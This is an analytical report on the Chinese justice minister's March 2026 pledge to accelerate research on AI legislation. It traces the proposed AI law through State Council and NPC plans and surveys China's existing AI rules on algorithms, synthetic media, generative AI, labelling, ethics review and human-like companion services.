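# The Chinese justice minister's March 2026 statement on AI legislation

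## What the minister said and who makes law in China

On 12 March 2026 China's Minister of Justice, He Rong, told reporters in Beijing that the country would accelerate research on legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) and the low-altitude economy. The low-altitude economy is commercial activity in airspace generally below 1,000 metres, such as drone delivery and aerial sightseeing. China already has binding rules on AI, most of them from one agency, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It has no national law on AI in general, and the minister's remark bears on whether and when it will get one.

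China still had no such law at the start of December 2026. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), which passes most national laws, had included AI in its plan for the year only as a project for "relevant parties" to study and draft, with deliberation if circumstances allowed, according to 法治日报's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). In early November, Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice was still arguing that AI-related legislation should go forward, 陈 reported in the Beijing News article *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* (2026).

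### The interview

The NPC, China's national legislature, meets in full once a year, in March. Its 2026 session closed on the afternoon of 12 March, with 2,762 of 2,878 deputies present (中国信息报, 2026). After the closing meeting, He Rong spoke at the "Ministers' Corridor", a press event where heads of government departments take questions during the session.

CCTV+, the state broadcaster's video service for foreign outlets, published translated clips the same afternoon under the title *China to strengthen legislation in key sectors, emerging fields, foreign-related domains* (2026). In the clips, the minister, He Rong, describes the year's legislative work in four areas. The first is the business environment, with regulations for a unified national market aimed at local protectionism, improper barriers to market entry and "rat-race competition". The second is science and technology. The minister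 said AI had become a "buzzword" at the "two sessions", the annual meetings of the NPC and the country's top political advisory body. This year the government would "accelerate research on legislation in fields such as artificial intelligence" and the low-altitude economy, revise the Road Traffic Safety Law and formulate regulations on airspace management. The third area is people's livelihoods, with regulations on water supply, medicines, road transport and housing safety. The fourth is opening-up, the official term for freer dealings with foreign economies, with laws and regulations to ease trade, investment and customs clearance.

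The minister gave AI half a sentence, in the middle of a list. In the same sentence, the minister said the government would "revise" a particular document on road traffic and "formulate" one on airspace. For AI, the minister named a field but no document, and said the government would accelerate research.

Events since March loosely fit that reading. In mid-September Vice Minister Li Mingzheng said the ministry had finished reviewing 37 legislative projects since January, and that the road traffic bill had gone to the NPC Standing Committee, according to 新京报's *今年以来司法部已审查完成37件立法项目* (2026). AI was not among Li's examples, but the list was not complete, so the omission is weak evidence that nothing had moved. Naming a document did not guarantee quick progress either. In July the ministry was still drafting the unified-market regulations, the first item on the March list, as the Xinhua reporter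 齐 noted in *法治中国建设成果丰硕 为经济社会高质量发展保驾护航* (2026).

"Key areas, emerging fields and foreign-related domains" is a standing formula for the ministry's legislative work. He Rong had already used it at a press conference six months earlier, as the China Daily reporter Li wrote in *Justice ministry aids national five year plan* (2025). At a government briefing on 27 May 2026, another vice minister, Wu Zeng, went through the market regulations, science and technology, and livelihoods in the same order. 环球网 covered the briefing in *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*. Wu used slightly stronger wording on AI, speaking of researching *and advancing* "comprehensive" legislation, meaning one law for AI as a whole. The word "comprehensive" does not occur in the March clips.

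### What the minister said about risk

*China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), from the official news agency Xinhua, gives the purpose as fostering technological innovation through a better legal framework. It also reports that the minister stressed the need to guard against potential risks and "ensure both development and security". The CCTV+ clips do not include the point about risk and security. In them, the second front is entirely about promoting innovation.

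He Rong probably did say the sentence about risk, although it is not in the video. The video is only two and a half minutes long, includes archive footage of robots and ports, and clearly omits some of what the minister said. CGTN's *China to step up legal efforts to further improve business environment* (2026) reports that the minister said in the same interview that a campaign against abusive enforcement had corrected more than 60,000 cases and cut companies' losses by nearly 30 billion yuan. *China to accelerate AI legislation, revise road-traffic safety law this year* (2026), a summary of the official statement by the regulatory news service MLex, adds a promise to protect workers in new forms of employment. Neither point is in the video, so a sentence about risk could easily have been cut too.

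The only English version of the minister's sentence is Xinhua's paraphrase, so anyone who quotes it is quoting a reporter's words, not the minister's. The paraphrase mentions the risks of AI without specifying them. "Development and security" is an official formula for pursuing growth and controlling risks together. Officials apply it to many policies, so its use here reveals little about what an AI law would contain.

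### "Research" in the text, "legislation" in the headlines

Xinhua kept the word "research" in its headline. MLex dropped it and wrote that China would "accelerate AI legislation". The headline of *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026), by the consultancy Trivium China, also omits the word, but the text mentions research into AI legislation. CGTN led with the business environment and left out AI.

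These are different predictions, because research on legislation can end in a bill or in advice to wait. A reader of the MLex headline would reasonably expect a bill on its way to the legislature, which the minister did not promise. The Trivium headline is even looser, because "regulation" in ordinary English includes the rules that Chinese agencies issue without going to the legislature. A few more agency rules would have made that headline true without any AI law. Faster research is presumably meant to bring legislation sooner, but the shortened headlines leave out that the minister was talking about preparation.

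### Laws, regulations and rules

"Legislation" in China covers several kinds of document, which differ in rank. Laws, passed by the full NPC or its Standing Committee, rank just below the constitution. Administrative regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, come next, followed by departmental rules, issued by one or more ministries or agencies. All three bind the companies and people they cover, but a lower-ranked document may not contradict a higher one, and the body that issued it must defer to any new law that conflicts with it. Provincial and city legislatures also pass local regulations.

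China had 286 laws in force at the end of August 2021, compared with more than 600 administrative regulations and over 10,000 local ones, according to 纪 (2021), in *中国法治建设的新进展、新成就*. The counts are old, but they give a fair idea of how much rarer it is to pass a law than to issue a lower-ranking rule.

The items on the March list differ in rank under this system, though the translation does not make that obvious. Road traffic already has a law, which the government would revise. Water supply, medicines, road transport and housing safety were to get what the minister called "administrative regulations". The minister gave no rank for AI. "Research on legislation in fields such as artificial intelligence" could describe work on a statute, a State Council regulation, or amendments to existing laws. On 31 July, Jiang Yi, spokesperson of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), partly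 clarified this by saying the government would speed up the legislative process for an "AI Law", as reported in IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

China's existing rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI belong to the lowest of the three national ranks. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, told 法治日报 that the requirements on algorithm registration, transparency and safety assessment should eventually move to a higher rank, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce.

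### Who does what

China's justice minister can move a draft law through the government but cannot enact it.

The Ministry of Justice is a department of the State Council. According to Xinhua, citing the ministry's website, its legislative duties are to plan legislative work overall, draft laws and administrative regulations or organise others to draft them, and coordinate the bodies involved. It is also responsible for carrying out criminal sentences and for public legal services. Sometimes the ministry leads the drafting itself, as Wu Zeng says it did for the revised Arbitration Law and regulations on commercial mediation. In other cases another department writes the first draft and the ministry reviews it before it goes further. Li Mingzheng's figure of 37 projects refers to this review work.

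By Wu's count, the State Council sent 60 bills to the NPC Standing Committee between 2021 and 2025 and made or revised administrative regulations 165 times. The State Council can complete an administrative regulation on its own, but the legislature decides when to take up a bill and whether to pass it.

The Standing Committee, which meets between the annual sessions, does most of the legislature's lawmaking. The full NPC passes a few statutes each March. On the day of He Rong's interview it adopted an environmental code, a law on ethnic unity and a law on national development planning, and President Xi Jinping signed the orders that made them law.

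Two other bodies matter for AI in particular. The CAC writes and enforces most of the existing rules, alone or jointly with other ministries, and can continue to do so with or without an AI law. A law would outrank those rules, though, and the CAC would have to bring them into line with it. The NDRC, the State Council's economic planning body, does not police chatbots but treats the AI Law as part of industrial policy. The summary by 央视新闻, *信息量密集！围绕人工智能 多部门最新部署* (2026), lists the law as one of six tasks, which also include domestic innovation, testing bases for AI applications and better monitoring of risks. That may be why the most direct promise of an AI Law in 2026 came from the NDRC and not from the justice minister.

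### How a bill becomes law: the private economy statute

The Private Economy Promotion Law, a statute on the treatment of private business, is a recent example of how these bodies work together, and He Rong played a central part in it. The process began when a plenary meeting of the Communist Party's Central Committee called for such a law. Both the State Council and the NPC Standing Committee put it on their legislative work plans for 2024. The Ministry of Justice and the NDRC then asked the Standing Committee's legal staff, the Legislative Affairs Commission, to join them in leading a drafting group. Seventeen central bodies took part. They collected existing policy documents, visited localities and met with private-sector organisations and experts.

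On 21 December 2024 Justice Minister He Rong presented the draft Private Economy Promotion Law to the Standing Committee. The minister's speech, *关于《中华人民共和国民营经济促进法（草案）》的说明* (2025), states that the State Council had entrusted He Rong with explaining the bill. The decision then lay with the Standing Committee, which passed the law on 30 April 2025. The law took effect on 20 May, according to officials at a press conference of the State Council's information office, 国新办 (2025).

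This bill was well placed to move quickly, because the Party had asked for the law by name and much of the text turned existing policy into statute. An AI law would have to settle questions on which policy is newer and the departments may well disagree. The sequence still helps in judging the March statement, because research and drafting come before the minister's speech to the Standing Committee and can take far longer than the few months the Standing Committee needed to pass this bill. The legislature's 2026 plan did not name who would draft AI legislation. It left that to "relevant parties", which could mean the Ministry of Justice, the NDRC, the CAC or all three.

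## What "research on legislation" means and how far the AI law has come

The minister's promise is no stronger in Chinese than in English. 覃建行, in Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), gives it as 加快研究人工智能等领域立法, to speed up the study of legislation in AI and other fields. The verb 研究 ("study" or "look into") is weaker than the "formulate" and "revise" that the minister used for other subjects.

Research is nonetheless a recognised step toward a statute. In its 2024 work plan, the NPC Standing Committee named five stages of lawmaking: adoption as a project, investigation, drafting, deliberation and promulgation. For a government bill, the Ministry of Justice also reviews the draft and the State Council then submits it for deliberation. The significance of the March statement depends on which stage the AI law had reached and how reliably projects at that stage move forward.

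### From research to promulgation

In research on legislation, officials determine whether the country needs a law and what it would have to regulate. They collect existing rules and policy papers, visit localities and companies, consult experts and debate whether a new statute would achieve anything that amending an old one could not. They may recommend drafting a law or waiting. The research does not oblige anyone to produce a draft, and the officials need not publish anything.

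Drafting begins when a body is given the job of writing the articles. For government bills, this is usually one ministry or several together. In the circular on its 2025 legislative plan, *国务院办公厅关于印发《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》的通知* (2025), the State Council told drafting departments to investigate, consult widely and submit a draft for review early enough to leave time for the later stages. If the draft touches on another department's responsibilities, they must negotiate with that department. If it changes the division of responsibilities, or creates permits, public spending or tax breaks, they need the consent of the offices in charge of those matters.

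A general AI law would have to settle which agency supervises AI companies, and it might well introduce permits or subsidies. Some of the delay in writing one is therefore likely to come from departments bargaining over these questions, and more research on AI would not shorten that bargaining.

The Ministry of Justice then reviews the draft and can return a deficient one to the drafting department for further study, so a project can go from review back to research. The State Council also told the ministry to take serious disagreements to a higher level before they drag on. When the Party leadership considers a bill important and urgent, the ministry may organise the drafting itself. Under that provision, He Rong's ministry could write an AI law without waiting for another department to start. By December 2026 it had not announced that it was doing so.

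The government commits itself to particular wording when the State Council approves the reviewed text and submits it to the Standing Committee as a bill. From then on, the legislature controls the timetable. The Standing Committee normally considers a bill at three sessions. After the first, it publishes the draft for comment, usually for at least 30 days. After the legislature passes the bill, the president signs an order promulgating the law.

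A bill can also stall in deliberation. The State Council had submitted a financial stability bill by September 2023, and the Standing Committee's plan for 2026 still listed it for further deliberation.

In practice, research and drafting overlap. The Standing Committee's plans use the phrase "investigation and drafting", and a team that is still studying a field may already have written some articles. The minister's use of the word "research" therefore shows only that the minister had no draft to announce in March, and someone in the government may already have had one.

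### What a place in a plan is worth

Chinese lawmakers publish their intentions in three documents, one for each five-year term of the legislature and two every year.

The Standing Committee released the current five-year plan on 7 September 2023. NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows the legislature, translated it in full. The plan lists 79 bills in Category I, which the Standing Committee considers fairly ripe and intends to take up before its term ends in 2028. Another 51 are in Category II, for submission once conditions are ripe. Category III consists of about a dozen subjects that need further study to determine which laws, if any, are necessary and feasible. The plan needs the Party leadership's approval, but it does not bind the Standing Committee, which adjusts its agenda over time.

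The Standing Committee's yearly plan has three categories: bills already before it (15 in 2026), bills it intends to consider for the first time (19 in 2026), and preparatory projects. It may set a month for a pending bill, as it did in 2024 and 2025, but it sets only the year for a new bill and no date for a preparatory project. Those responsible for preparatory projects are to carry out research and drafting, and the Standing Committee will schedule deliberation as circumstances allow (视情). NPC Observer (2024) calls these "backup projects" and expects most of them to become law eventually, though probably not to reach the Standing Committee in the year of the plan.

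The record since then fits that description. Preparatory status is a fair sign that a law will come, but it doesn't reliably show when. In 2024 the Standing Committee named 22 laws to make or amend as preparatory projects. By the 2026 plan, fourteen had moved up to a deliberation list and had not returned. The other eight were on the 2026 preparatory list, including an amendment to the State Compensation Law, which had moved up in 2025 and then back down. A telecommunications law has been a preparatory project every year from 2023 to 2026.

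AI is in a weaker position than those 22 because the Standing Committee has not named an AI law. It mentions AI after the named projects, in a list of subjects that in 2026 also included taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. "Legislative projects" on the healthy development of AI could mean a single law, several laws or amendments to existing ones.

The State Council's yearly plan has two lists of bills. The first contains bills the government intends to submit that year (拟提请) and names the department responsible for drafting each one. The second contains bills it is preparing to submit (预备提请), with no department or date. Five of the 16 bills on the first list in 2025, including the road traffic bill, were delayed and appeared on it again in 2026. The State Council also lets departments continue studying projects that are on neither list if they are already under study.

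Bills sometimes reach the Standing Committee sooner than its annual plan indicates. The committee was to consider ten bills at its session of 25 to 28 August 2026, and the subjects in the headline of NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) include the legal profession and defence mobilisation. The committee's plan for the year had listed the Lawyers Law as preparatory and had not named the National Defence Mobilisation Law. However, the translation in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) shows that the State Council had both on its firm list in May, with drafting departments. An AI bill could presumably move ahead of the plan in the same way, but a government department would first need to have a draft ready.

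### How long earlier laws took

The Personal Information Protection Law, China's general statute on personal data, gives an idea of how long legislation can take. The Standing Committee put it in Category I of its five-year plan in September 2018. It first considered a draft in October 2020, 25 months later, and published the text for comment that month. It considered a second draft in April 2021 and passed the law on 20 August 2021, after ten months of deliberation. The law took effect on 1 November 2021, three years and two months after it was listed. About two thirds of that time passed before the public could read an official draft.

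That law started with a firm place in the five-year plan, which an AI law has never had. The finance law, a general statute on the financial sector, is a closer match. In its 2024 plan, the Standing Committee called for research on "a comprehensive law on finance" and on AI legislation in the same sentence. The 2025 plan listed the finance law by title among the bills for first deliberation. The central bank and three financial regulators drafted it jointly. By mid-September 2026 the government had submitted the bill to the Standing Committee, according to Xinhua.

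The finance law shows that a comprehensive law with several agencies behind it can go from a research item to a bill in under two and a half years. Finance is an old field of regulation with statutes to build on, so there is no reason to expect an AI law to move quite as fast. But by the autumn of 2026 the finance law was two stages further on, while the AI law was still at the research stage where both had started.

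### The draft that left the list

The government was the first to name an AI law. The State Council (2023) released its legislative plan for that year on 6 June. The State Council's annex to the plan, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), lists a draft AI law among 34 bills that the government was preparing to submit. The annex gives a drafting department for each of the 17 bills on the firmer list, but for none of these 34.

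Two days later, Global Times wrongly reported in *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) that the Standing Committee would receive the draft in 2023. The State Council distinguishes between "preparing to submit" and "intending to submit", and a reader who knew the difference would not have expected a bill that year. The error is understandable, since the two phrases sound much alike in English.

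The legislature's own plan for 2023, released on 29 May, had given even less reason to expect an AI law. It had 35 bills for deliberation and 25 backup projects. NPC Observer's *China's National Legislature Releases 2023 Legislative Plan* (2023) lists a telecommunications law and a cybercrime law among the new laws in the backup projects, but no AI law.

The five-year plan of September 2023 does not include an AI law either. It mentions AI once, in a general clause at the end of Category I. Under that clause, the Standing Committee will schedule a new law, an amendment or a formal decision at an appropriate time if the Party leadership's decisions on certain matters, including "the healthy development of artificial intelligence", require one. This allows for an AI law but does not commit anyone to writing one. AI is also absent from Category III, which covers subjects that need more research,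 including data ownership and internet governance.

The government and the legislature came closest to sharing a project in May 2024. The Standing Committee released its plan on 8 May, with AI among the preparatory subjects. The State Council released its own plan a day later (State Council, *China to step up legislation for 2024*, 2024), and again listed the draft AI law as a preparatory project, according to the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024). On 11 July Wang Hongyu, head of the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, gave a keynote speech on AI legislation at an internet law conference in Beijing. The government had still not said who would write the draft.

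The State Council's plan of 4 May 2025 no longer lists the draft AI law that was there a year earlier, either among the 16 bills for submission or the 25 in preparation. The plan mentions AI legislation only in one sentence at the end of a paragraph on science, education and culture, which calls for advancing "legislative work for the healthy development of AI" (推进人工智能健康发展立法工作).

The government can do what that sentence says without an AI law. Zhi Zhenfeng, the legal scholar who spoke to 法治日报 about the 2026 plans, considers the AI provisions that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law part of China's AI legislation. On that view, the government had advanced legislative work on AI without submitting an AI bill.

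The State Council gave no reason for the change. The published circular is marked as abridged, so the full version may contain more. The State Council may have decided that a single statute was premature, or it may only have adopted the legislature's wording, since the five-year plan of 2023 used the phrase "the healthy development of AI". The second explanation seems less likely, because the Telecommunications Law and other slow-moving bills stayed on the preparatory list, and the State Council could easily have left the AI law there too.

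The Standing Committee's instruction on AI, to get on with research and drafting and to schedule deliberation as circumstances allow, is the same to the character in its 2024, 2025 and 2026 plans. The committee did change the subject listed next to AI in that sentence each year, from internet governance to online offences and then to online abuse.

NPC deputies, who can propose bills themselves, had no more success. They submitted 268 bills in 2025, and the NPC's special committees reported on them at the end of the year. Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* describes an AI law as a recurring proposal on which the committees gave no meaningful update.

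When He Rong spoke in March 2026, the AI law had already been on a government list twice and had come off it. The minister's promise of faster research therefore looks more like an attempt to revive a project than the start of one.

### The wording in 2026

Officials and official plans returned to the subject at least seven times between March and November.

| Date | Who | What they announced | For what |
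|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Zhao Leji, chairman of the NPC Standing Committee | Strengthen research | Legislation in AI and other sectors |
| 12 March | He Rong, Minister of Justice | Accelerate research | Legislation in fields such as AI |
| 11 May | State Council, work plan | Accelerate and advance | Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 11 May | NPC Standing Committee, work plan | Get on with research and drafting; deliberate as circumstances allow | Legislative projects on the healthy development of AI |
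| 27 May | Wu Zeng, Vice Minister of Justice | Accelerate research and advancement | Comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI |
| 31 July | Jiang Yi, NDRC spokesperson | Accelerate the legislative process | "AI Law" (in a news headline) |
| 3 November | Wang Ruomeng, NDRC | Accelerate and advance | Basic, comprehensive AI legislation |

Zhao Leji delivered the Standing Committee's annual report to the full NPC three days before the minister spoke. China Daily's *Top legislature supports reform, development through quality legislation* (2026) quotes the report on several projects. The Standing Committee would "advance the formulation" of laws on state-owned assets, finance, financial stability and Antarctic activities, and would make a law on cross-border corruption, but on AI it would "strengthen research on legislation". MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research,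 road traffic revisions for 2026* (2026) also lists a law on public-interest litigation by prosecutors among those Zhao wanted to formulate during the year.

The minister's statement of 12 March therefore contained little new. The head of the legislature had already told the NPC that AI was a matter for research. The minister, He Rong, repeated this for the government and added a remark about speed.

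Zhao's distinction between formulating a law and researching one turned out to be informative. By 6 November, the Standing Committee had passed three of the six laws that Zhao proposed to formulate: those on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctica. The government had submitted the finance law. No bill had appeared on AI, the only one of these subjects that Zhao had assigned to research.

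According to Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026), the State Council and the Standing Committee both released their 2026 plans on 11 May. The State Council's wording was the firmest it had used since it dropped the draft law. According to the Chinese text in 法治日报, it wanted to "accelerate and advance" (加快推进) "comprehensive" legislation for the healthy development of AI, whereas in 2025 it had wanted only to advance legislative work. It also called for better legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses of AI. Whether China needs a comprehensive law as well as separate ones is disputed.

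This passage is in the plan's introduction. The lists that follow contain 14 bills for submission, 28 bills in preparation and 24 administrative regulations to make or revise, with further regulations in preparation. None of them includes AI legislation. In National Law Review's translation, a last group covers urgent projects, including those that would develop "new productive forces", and anything else the Party leadership or the State Council assigns, so an AI bill could still be added that way. The 2026 sentence on AI legislation is more emphatic than the 2023 entry, but it does not name an AI law as that entry did.

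The Standing Committee's plan gives more reason to doubt that the March statement signalled a change. The committee's chairpersons approved the plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, more than five weeks after the minister's interview. They could have moved AI to the list of bills for first deliberation in that revision, but they left it among the preparatory projects.

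On 27 May Wu Zeng, speaking for the Ministry of Justice, put "research" back in front of "advancement", as the Chinese text in 环球网 shows. The State Council had left the word out of its plan 16 days earlier, and NDRC officials did not use it in July or November. The wording therefore depended on who was speaking and did not grow steadily stronger over the year. The legislature's chairman and the two justice officials spoke of research, while the cabinet's plan and the NDRC referred to advancing legislation.

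A possible reason is that the ministry and the legislature would have to produce the text, while the NDRC was publicly presenting a programme for the AI industry. If so, the justice officials' wording better reflects how far the work has come.

The July announcement is weaker evidence than it looks. The headline of the IT之家 report uses the title "AI Law", but the article does not quote Jiang Yi on legislation. It quotes Jiang on monitoring the risks of AI, on its effects on employment, and on letting AI, as a "thousand-li horse", run both fast and steadily. The state broadcaster 央视新闻 also listed the law among the NDRC's tasks, so Jiang probably did mention it, but an editor may have supplied the exact title.

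The NDRC's next statement does not contain the title. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, spoke of 基础性综合性立法, "basic, comprehensive legislation", which Wang said would form the main framework of a system of AI laws and regulations. The word "basic" was new and suggests a law of general principles on which more detailed rules would rest. Much of the rest, including the passage on data, computing power, algorithms and particular uses, repeated the State Council's plan from May. Wang added safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

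Wang also said the government would systematically review what it had learned from governing AI so far, 覃建行 reported. Such a review belongs to the research stage, so the NDRC was still describing part of the research as future work eight months after the minister promised to accelerate it.

### Whether the work has sped up

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether research on AI legislation did "accelerate", because most such research leaves no public record. They can only look for results that faster research would produce sooner: a named draft on a government list, a department responsible for it, a text for public comment, or a place on the agenda of a Standing Committee session. None of these was public by early December 2026.

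In September the Ministry of Justice reported that it had finished reviewing 37 projects since January. This is weak evidence that an AI law was falling behind, because the ministry reviews drafts that departments have handed in. All the examples in the Xinhua report came from the State Council's firm lists for 2026: the finance law, the road traffic bill, and regulations on integrated circuits, housing funds and mineral resources. Each had at least one drafting department by May, while AI legislation had no drafting department. Even if the ministry had worked twice as fast, it would have had no AI draft to finish, unless some department had written one without saying so. The figure does make it unlikely that a backlog at the ministry was the main obstacle.

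The Standing Committee session that closed on 6 November is a better test, because an AI bill could have been submitted to it. No AI law was among the measures lawmakers passed, which according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) were laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and Antarctic activities, a revised Water Law and a decision amending 15 other laws.

Several of these laws were once at the stage AI legislation had reached. The public-interest litigation law was a preparatory project in 2024, and the Antarctic law and the Water Law revision were preparatory projects in 2025. The Antarctic law is the most encouraging precedent for supporters of an AI law, because it was not among the 130 projects in the five-year plan either, yet it went from preparatory project to statute in about a year and a half. Being left out of the five-year plan therefore does not explain why the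 AI law has not moved. However, the Antarctic law already had a title when it was a preparatory project, while AI legislation has none in the Standing Committee's plans.

Lawmakers voted on one AI matter that day, ratifying the agreement that establishes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body that Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. The agreement covers governments' obligations to the organisation and to each other. It does not set testing or disclosure rules for Chinese developers, or determine who pays for harm. Because ratification is also a decision of the Standing Committee, a headline that combines "China's legislature" with "AI" could easily give the impression that it had passed an AI law. The vote suggests that the Standing Committee was willing to deal with AI when it had a finished text to consider.

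Officials can reconcile faster research with the lack of a bill. Zhi Zhenfeng told 法治日报 that China makes rules for separate uses of AI first and will write a unified law when conditions are ripe. On that view, a year of research that ends without a draft is not a failure, and the government may have spent 2026 deciding what the law should leave to other rules. But the same view would also be consistent with five more years without a draft. Unless someone says which conditions have to be met, and by when, nobody can show that officials have broken a promise to accelerate.

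The Personal Information Protection Law, the last big technology statute, took effect 38 months after it first appeared in a five-year plan. By December 2026, 42 months after the State Council first listed a draft AI law, the Standing Committee had not yet held a first deliberation on it. The 2023 listing was a looser commitment, so the AI law has not missed any government deadline. It has still moved more slowly than the Personal Information Protection Law did, although AI has changed much faster than the technology that law covers.

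Yang Xiangbin called for AI-related legislation in early November, but that is not evidence that the Ministry of Justice had a draft. Yang heads the ministry's bureau for public legal services and, as 陈 reported, was speaking at a seminar on international commercial rules.

The Standing Committee's next regular session would normally fall in late December. If it took up an AI bill then and the bill moved at the pace of the data law, it would pass around October 2027, a few months before the committee's term ends. A bill that reached the committee after the spring of 2027 would probably run into the next term. The next committee could still take it over, as the current one did with 17 pending bills from its predecessor in 2023.

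The chairpersons of the Standing Committee approved the legislative plans for 2024, 2025 and 2026 in principle the December before each year began, and the public saw the final versions only in spring. They may therefore decide before the end of 2026 whether to move AI to the list of bills for deliberation. If they follow past practice, the public would not learn of the decision until about May 2027.

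## The AI rules already in force and what a national law could add

China has many AI rules but no AI law. In April, 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 (2026), three lawyers at the firm Han Kun, listed seven sets of rules in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, six final and one still a draft. They consider these the basic framework of AI regulation in China. Ministries and agencies wrote the seven sets over four years, each for a particular technique, use or risk.

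| Rules on | In effect from | Who must comply | Filing and assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 1 March 2022 | Online services that use algorithms to select, rank or generate information | Algorithm filing and security assessment if the service can influence the public |
| Synthetic media | 10 January 2023 | Services that generate or alter media, and their technical suppliers | The same, plus assessment of tools that edit faces or voices |
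| Generative AI services | 15 August 2023 | Anyone offering generative AI to the mainland public | Algorithm filing and security assessment if the service can influence the public |
| Content labelling | September 2025 | Services that generate content and platforms that spread it | Platforms check for labels when they list an app |
| Ethics review | Spring 2026 | Universities, research and medical institutions, companies | Registration of an ethics committee; expert review of high-risk work |
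| Human-like companions | 15 July 2026 | Services that offer continuing emotional interaction | Assessment report to the provincial office of the CAC; algorithm filing |

Under the 2022 and 2023 rules, much depends on whether a service has "public opinion properties" or the capacity for "social mobilization", neither of which the rules define. A general chatbot will discuss public affairs with anyone who asks, so its provider would be unwise to assume that neither phrase applies.

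### The filing system

Four agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms on 31 December 2021, creating a filing system that later rules reuse. The provisions define "recommendation" broadly, to include search filters, rankings, systems that assign orders to couriers, and algorithms that generate content (English text by Toner, Creemers and Webster, 2022, in *Translation*). Providers must let users switch off personalisation and must explain in outline how the algorithm works. They may not design it to encourage addiction or overspending, or use shoppers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices.

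A provider that can influence or mobilise the public must file within ten working days of starting the service. It submits its name, the form and field of the service, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the information it intends to publish. The CAC or its provincial office then has 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app. The provider has ten working days to report a change and 20 to cancel the filing after closing the service.

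As written, this is a registration requirement rather than a licensing one. The company may already be operating when it files, and the only ground for refusal the provisions mention is incomplete paperwork.

The provisions also require these providers to carry out a security assessment, but they set no fine for skipping it and refer officials to other laws and rules. They do the same for breaches of the articles on minors, couriers' pay and price discrimination. By contrast, if a company fails to file and then refuses to correct this, or the case is serious, officials can suspend its information updates and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

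### Synthetic media, generative AI and labels

A year later the CAC and two ministries extended filing to "deep synthesis", the official term for generating or altering media with AI. The rules, translated in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents as *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), also bind companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service. Providers must verify users' identities before letting them publish, and review both what users enter and what the system produces. If a tool edits a person's face or voice, the provider must prompt the user to get that person's consent. Face swaps, cloned voices and chatbot text that might mislead the public need a conspicuous label, which nobody may remove. The provisions contain no fines of their own.

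Seven agencies then issued the measures on generative AI on 10 July 2023. The measures cover companies that offer a model through a programming interface as well as those that run a chatbot, according to the text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). They do not cover research or internal use that never reaches the public. A provider has the same responsibility as a producer of online content, so it cannot disclaim the model's output as someone else's speech. The output must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and must not incite subversion, promote ethnic hatred or spread false information. The agencies list political harms first, but they also include discrimination, invasion of privacy and damage to users' health.

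PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) notes that the agencies proposed fines in the draft and then dropped them. Officials apply the penalties in existing statutes where these cover the breach. Where no statute does, they can warn the provider, criticise it publicly or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The agencies could have kept a small fine, so the weak penalties were partly a choice.

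Since September 2025, the labelling measures have set out in more detail what providers must do under the three earlier rules. They distinguish explicit labels, which users can perceive, from implicit ones, according to Sidley's translation, *China Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Providers must also put explicit labels in the files that users download or copy, according to Rahmat Lim's *China further regulates AI-generated content*. The implicit label is stored in the file's metadata and includes the provider's name or code and a number for the item. A mandatory national standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, specifies the labelling methods.

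The 2022 provisions already required a recommendation service that finds unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. A service that refuses risks the same fine of up to 100,000 yuan.

### The rules of 2026

In the spring of 2026, regulators turned from what AI systems produce to how they affect their users. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) links several documents from that period to a shared concern that people will become attached to machines that behave like humans.

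The ethics review measures, issued by ten government departments, have the widest scope. The law firm Latham & Watkins dates them to 20 March, which may be when they were signed, while 段 and colleagues say they were published and took effect on 2 April. Universities, research institutions and companies whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees, register them on a national platform and report every year. Outside experts must recheck three kinds of project: human–machine systems with a strong effect on emotions or health, models able to steer public consciousness, and highly autonomous systems for safety-sensitive settings. A project can skip the recheck if it has already completed a CAC filing that included an ethics review.

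The ethics measures apply to AI before it becomes a product, which the generative AI measures mostly do not, and they also help companies comply. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* describes service centres and standard assessment tools for companies, and presents the combination of review and support as the framework's most distinctive feature.

Five agencies, including the CAC and the NDRC, issued the measures on human-like companion services on 10 April. They apply to AI that imitates a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants and teaching tools unless these offer such interaction. Providers must assess a service before launch, after a major technical change, when a security risk appears, and when the service reaches one million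 registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026) provides the full text in Japanese.

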